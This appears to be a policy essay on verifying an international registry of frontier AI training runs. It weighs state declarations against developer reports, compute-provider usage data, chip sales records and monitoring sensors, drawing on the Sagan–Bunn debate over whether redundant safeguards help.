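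Reporting would cost governments more than it would cost developers, because governments have to collect evidence that developers can look up. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a commission to oversee frontier AI companies, part of a proposed ballot measure, would probably cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The commission would do much more than count chips, so an office that only gathered evidence might cost less. But even $20 million a year, split among 15 developers, would come to $1.3 million each, about 20 times the cost of their own forms.

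New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulatory office's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A compulsory levy like this is safer than letting developers choose and pay their own inspectors, as European carmakers did. Much of such an office's cost is fixed. A country with one large data centre needs nearly the same legal powers and expertise as a country with ten, so small countries might do better to share an office.

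The international body's routine work should be cheap too. EITI administrators compare thousands of payments for a modest fee, and an AI registry would have only a few dozen runs. Disputes would cost more. Suppose 40 runs a year produce 12 discrepancies, and letters settle 9 of them. If each of the other 3 takes 2,000 hours of lawyers', engineers' and inspectors' time, the total would be 6,000 hours, more than Commerce expected for all companies' forms combined. With so few developers above the threshold, one bitter dispute could sharply raise a year's costs.

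### Deadlines, leaks and quarrels

Developers in the United States already face conflicting rules about reporting safety incidents. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York gives them 72 hours, according to FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. New York amended its law, which takes effect in January 2027, to match some of California's key definitions, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes other provisions as a marked departure. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

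Rules on training runs could conflict in the same way. A company that committed in early May to a run above both the EU's threshold and Commerce's proposed one would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but Commerce's proposal would have given it until 15 July. The Commission counts the compute used for a model over its whole life, whereas Commerce would have counted each run separately. If a government used its domestic definition in its state declaration, that declaration could differ from the developer's report even if all the data was accurate. The agreement should therefore set its own definitions and deadlines for both reports, whatever national law requires.

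A second report also means a second copy of sensitive data. Commerce called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, although companies would have sent the quarterly notices by email. If Commerce and the international body each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 4 per cent. The international body would also be the more attractive target, because it would hold information about every developer in every member country.

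The body could reduce this risk by deleting the details of a run once the two entries matched and keeping only the hashes. If a question came up later, each party would have to produce a file that gave the same hash. This would work only if the agreement required both parties to keep their copies.

The registry itself needn't delay training, but a government could delay it if, after an embarrassing discrepancy, it began asking companies to get its approval before filing. Each approval might take only a few days, but the process would also let the government copy the company's figures.

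A developer that resented its government's declaration could also withdraw from voluntary testing. The government would then know less about what the company's models can do, though it would know more about the company's chips.

### One form for two recipients

A developer could save work by sending the same form to its government and the international body at the same time. The developer's staff would follow one set of definitions, and its lawyers would check one document. New York has a similar arrangement for incident reports. A new office there may approve federal rules as an alternative standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a company might be able to meet state and federal requirements by following one set of rules.

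Sending the form directly to the body prevents the government from softening it, but a run that the developer leaves out will still be missing from both copies. The single form would save the most money by making the government's evidence-gathering office unnecessary, but without that office the state declaration would not be independent.

A better compromise is to use the same layout, definitions and site numbers in both reports, but have the developer and the government fill in the chips, dates and FLOP separately. The government could still receive the developer's form for regulatory purposes, but only after sealing its own declaration. The developer would then write only one report, and the government couldn't use that report to prepare its declaration.

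### Could a second reporter make things worse?

Adding a second safeguard can reduce safety. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued this about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 2001 attacks had led to calls for more guards. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length.

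One is that an extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others. Sagan's example is a jet on which 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a flight, an invented figure that is far too high for a real jet. It then has a 0.4 per cent chance of bringing down the plane by itself and a 0.6 per cent chance of failing harmlessly, unless all the engines do. With n engines, the chance of a crash is:

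1 − 0.996ⁿ + 0.006ⁿ

This gives 1.0 per cent with one engine, 0.8 per cent with two and 1.2 per cent with three. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this is why more than 100 reviewers missed an error in NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The spacecraft crashed, apparently because its switches were installed upside down.

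The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's decision-making rules.

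Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend on how strong these effects are, which nobody had measured publicly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so six guards are useless. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The group's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added.

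A second guard helps even on Sagan's numbers. Two guards who are each 60 per cent effective would together be 84 per cent effective (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 75 per cent for one guard. The engine example also favours two over one. Sagan's warning therefore applies more strongly to adding a third or sixth safeguard than to adding a second.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three effects. Hiring more guards could backfire if some were infiltrators, while shirking mainly wasted effort. Overcompensation did no damage by itself but left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results still depend on the assumed strengths of the effects, so they don't settle Bunn's objection.

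Adding a second reporter would leave more runs unreported only if shirking were severe. Suppose a developer omits 10 per cent of runs when it knows it is the only reporter, but once the state reports too, both become careless and omit equal shares. If their omissions are independent, each would have to omit more than about 32 per cent of runs before more than 10 per cent were missing from both reports. With a correlation of 0.5, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent, because both would tend to miss the same runs.

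Developers and states are also less tempted to shirk than guards are. A lazy guard can go unnoticed among the others, whereas a run that a developer leaves out may appear in the state's declaration. Bunn makes a similar point about infiltrators, saying that a larger guard force has enough people to require that nobody does a critical task alone. But a government can still shirk by copying the developer's filing, and comparing the two reports wouldn't reveal it.

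Overcompensation is probably the bigger danger for an AI registry. Member states might cut inspections because the two reports keep matching, much as people took EITI's comparisons as proof that the data was reliable. But the reports could still match if a secrecy order removed the same run from both, just as the cold affected both of Challenger's seals. The agreement could therefore set a minimum number of inspections that doesn't fall when the match rate rises.

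### Compute providers as the second source

A developer that rents chips leaves a record with the company that owns them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. It compares the providers to banks, which must check customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering.

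Heim and colleagues think the billing and usage data that providers already hold is probably enough to develop ways of telling a large training run from other work and measuring its compute, without access to the customer's code or data. Without that access, providers couldn't currently identify the type of training data or confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test. A registry of training runs needs neither of these facts, so the provider's usage data would cover most of what the body wants.

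Lu thinks American law would probably let the government require objective figures, such as the computing power used and how long a run lasted. But making providers open encrypted data could violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and making them build tools to decrypt it could count as compelled speech. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that providers report when foreign customers train certain large models, including the customer's name, address and source of payment. Under the proposal, reporting would also depend on whether a model could help with cyberattacks, which a provider could hardly judge from a customer's bill.

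The main weakness is that some leading developers own their data centres. Meta and Google can supply their own compute, and Heim and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have had close partnerships with their providers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply themselves. This prevents an obvious loophole but doesn't add an independent source, because a report from Google's cloud division about a run by its AI division would still come from Google. A provider with a large investment in its customer may also have reason to withhold information.

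### Chip records and monitoring devices

Records of chip sales come from the sellers, so a developer can't easily change them, and the records also cover chips in the developer's own data centres. New export controls should add to these records. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A licence application gives the government a record of a sale it might otherwise miss.

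But chip records show only where a run could take place, and even a small gap in them could hide one. If a country has a million AI chips and the records account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 50,000 would be enough for the whole run in the earlier example. Smuggling and resale can create such gaps, and so can a domestic chip industry that doesn't report its sales to anyone abroad.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes three technical ways to find out what the chips are doing: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Features inside the chips could reveal the most, but existing chips might not be secure enough and might need replacing. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips. With sensors, inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on separate, trusted computers and check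 that the declared work's total compute matched what the sensors had recorded. This check would replace the state's guess about utilisation.

According to the study, developers could probably get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. The study also proposes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need less new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. The table roughly compares the options.

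| Source | Independence from the developer | Coverage | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State declaration | High if the state gathers its own evidence, none if it copies | Sites the state knows about | Probably millions of dollars a year | Moderate |
| Compute provider | High for an unrelated company, little for an owner or partner | Mainly rented chips | Low, because bills already exist | Low for usage totals, high for code and data |
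| Chip sales and ownership records | High | Location and number of chips, but not their use | Low | Low |
| Chip features, taps and sensors | High if nobody can tamper with them | Sites that have them | High, but nobody knows how high | High without strong privacy protections |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Depends on the staff's loyalty | Any run the staff know about | Low | Moderate |

No other source in the table is clearly better than a state declaration for every run. For runs on rented chips, a compute provider unrelated to the developer is probably better, since it knows more about the work than the state does and has less reason to protect the developer. The provider could report directly to the body, so that a government wanting to hide a run could not withhold the provider's data.

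### When a state declaration still adds something

A state declaration adds most where developers own their chips. Suppose there are 100 runs, half on rented chips and half in developers' own data centres, and developers omit 20 per cent of each half from their reports. If outside providers independently omit 10 per cent of the rented runs, only 1 rented run will be missing from both reports. The 10 runs that developers omit from their own data centres will all stay missing, because no outside provider is there to report them. A state that independently omitted 30 per cent of all runs would reveal about 8 of these 11 missing runs, including 7 at developers' own sites. These rates are all invented, but they suggest that a government with few inspectors should send them to data centres that developers own.

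A state can also declare that its list of large data centres is complete. A compute provider can vouch only for its own buildings and a chip seller only for its own sales, but a government has the legal power to ask every seller, electricity company and provider in the country. This makes it the natural party to sign such a declaration. The declaration might still be wrong, but officials would at least have to ask these companies before signing it.

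The signature also makes the state legally answerable to the other members, because a government that signs a false declaration has broken its agreement with them. A false report from a compute provider is a matter for the provider's own government, which may have to decide whether to prosecute. A government that signs therefore has some reason to check the developer's figures, even if it has no evidence of its own and only copies them into the declaration.

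If all large runs in a country use chips rented from unrelated companies, the cheapest workable arrangement might be for those companies to send usage totals directly to the body. The government would then sign only the list of sites and inspect a few sites each year to check that nothing was missing.
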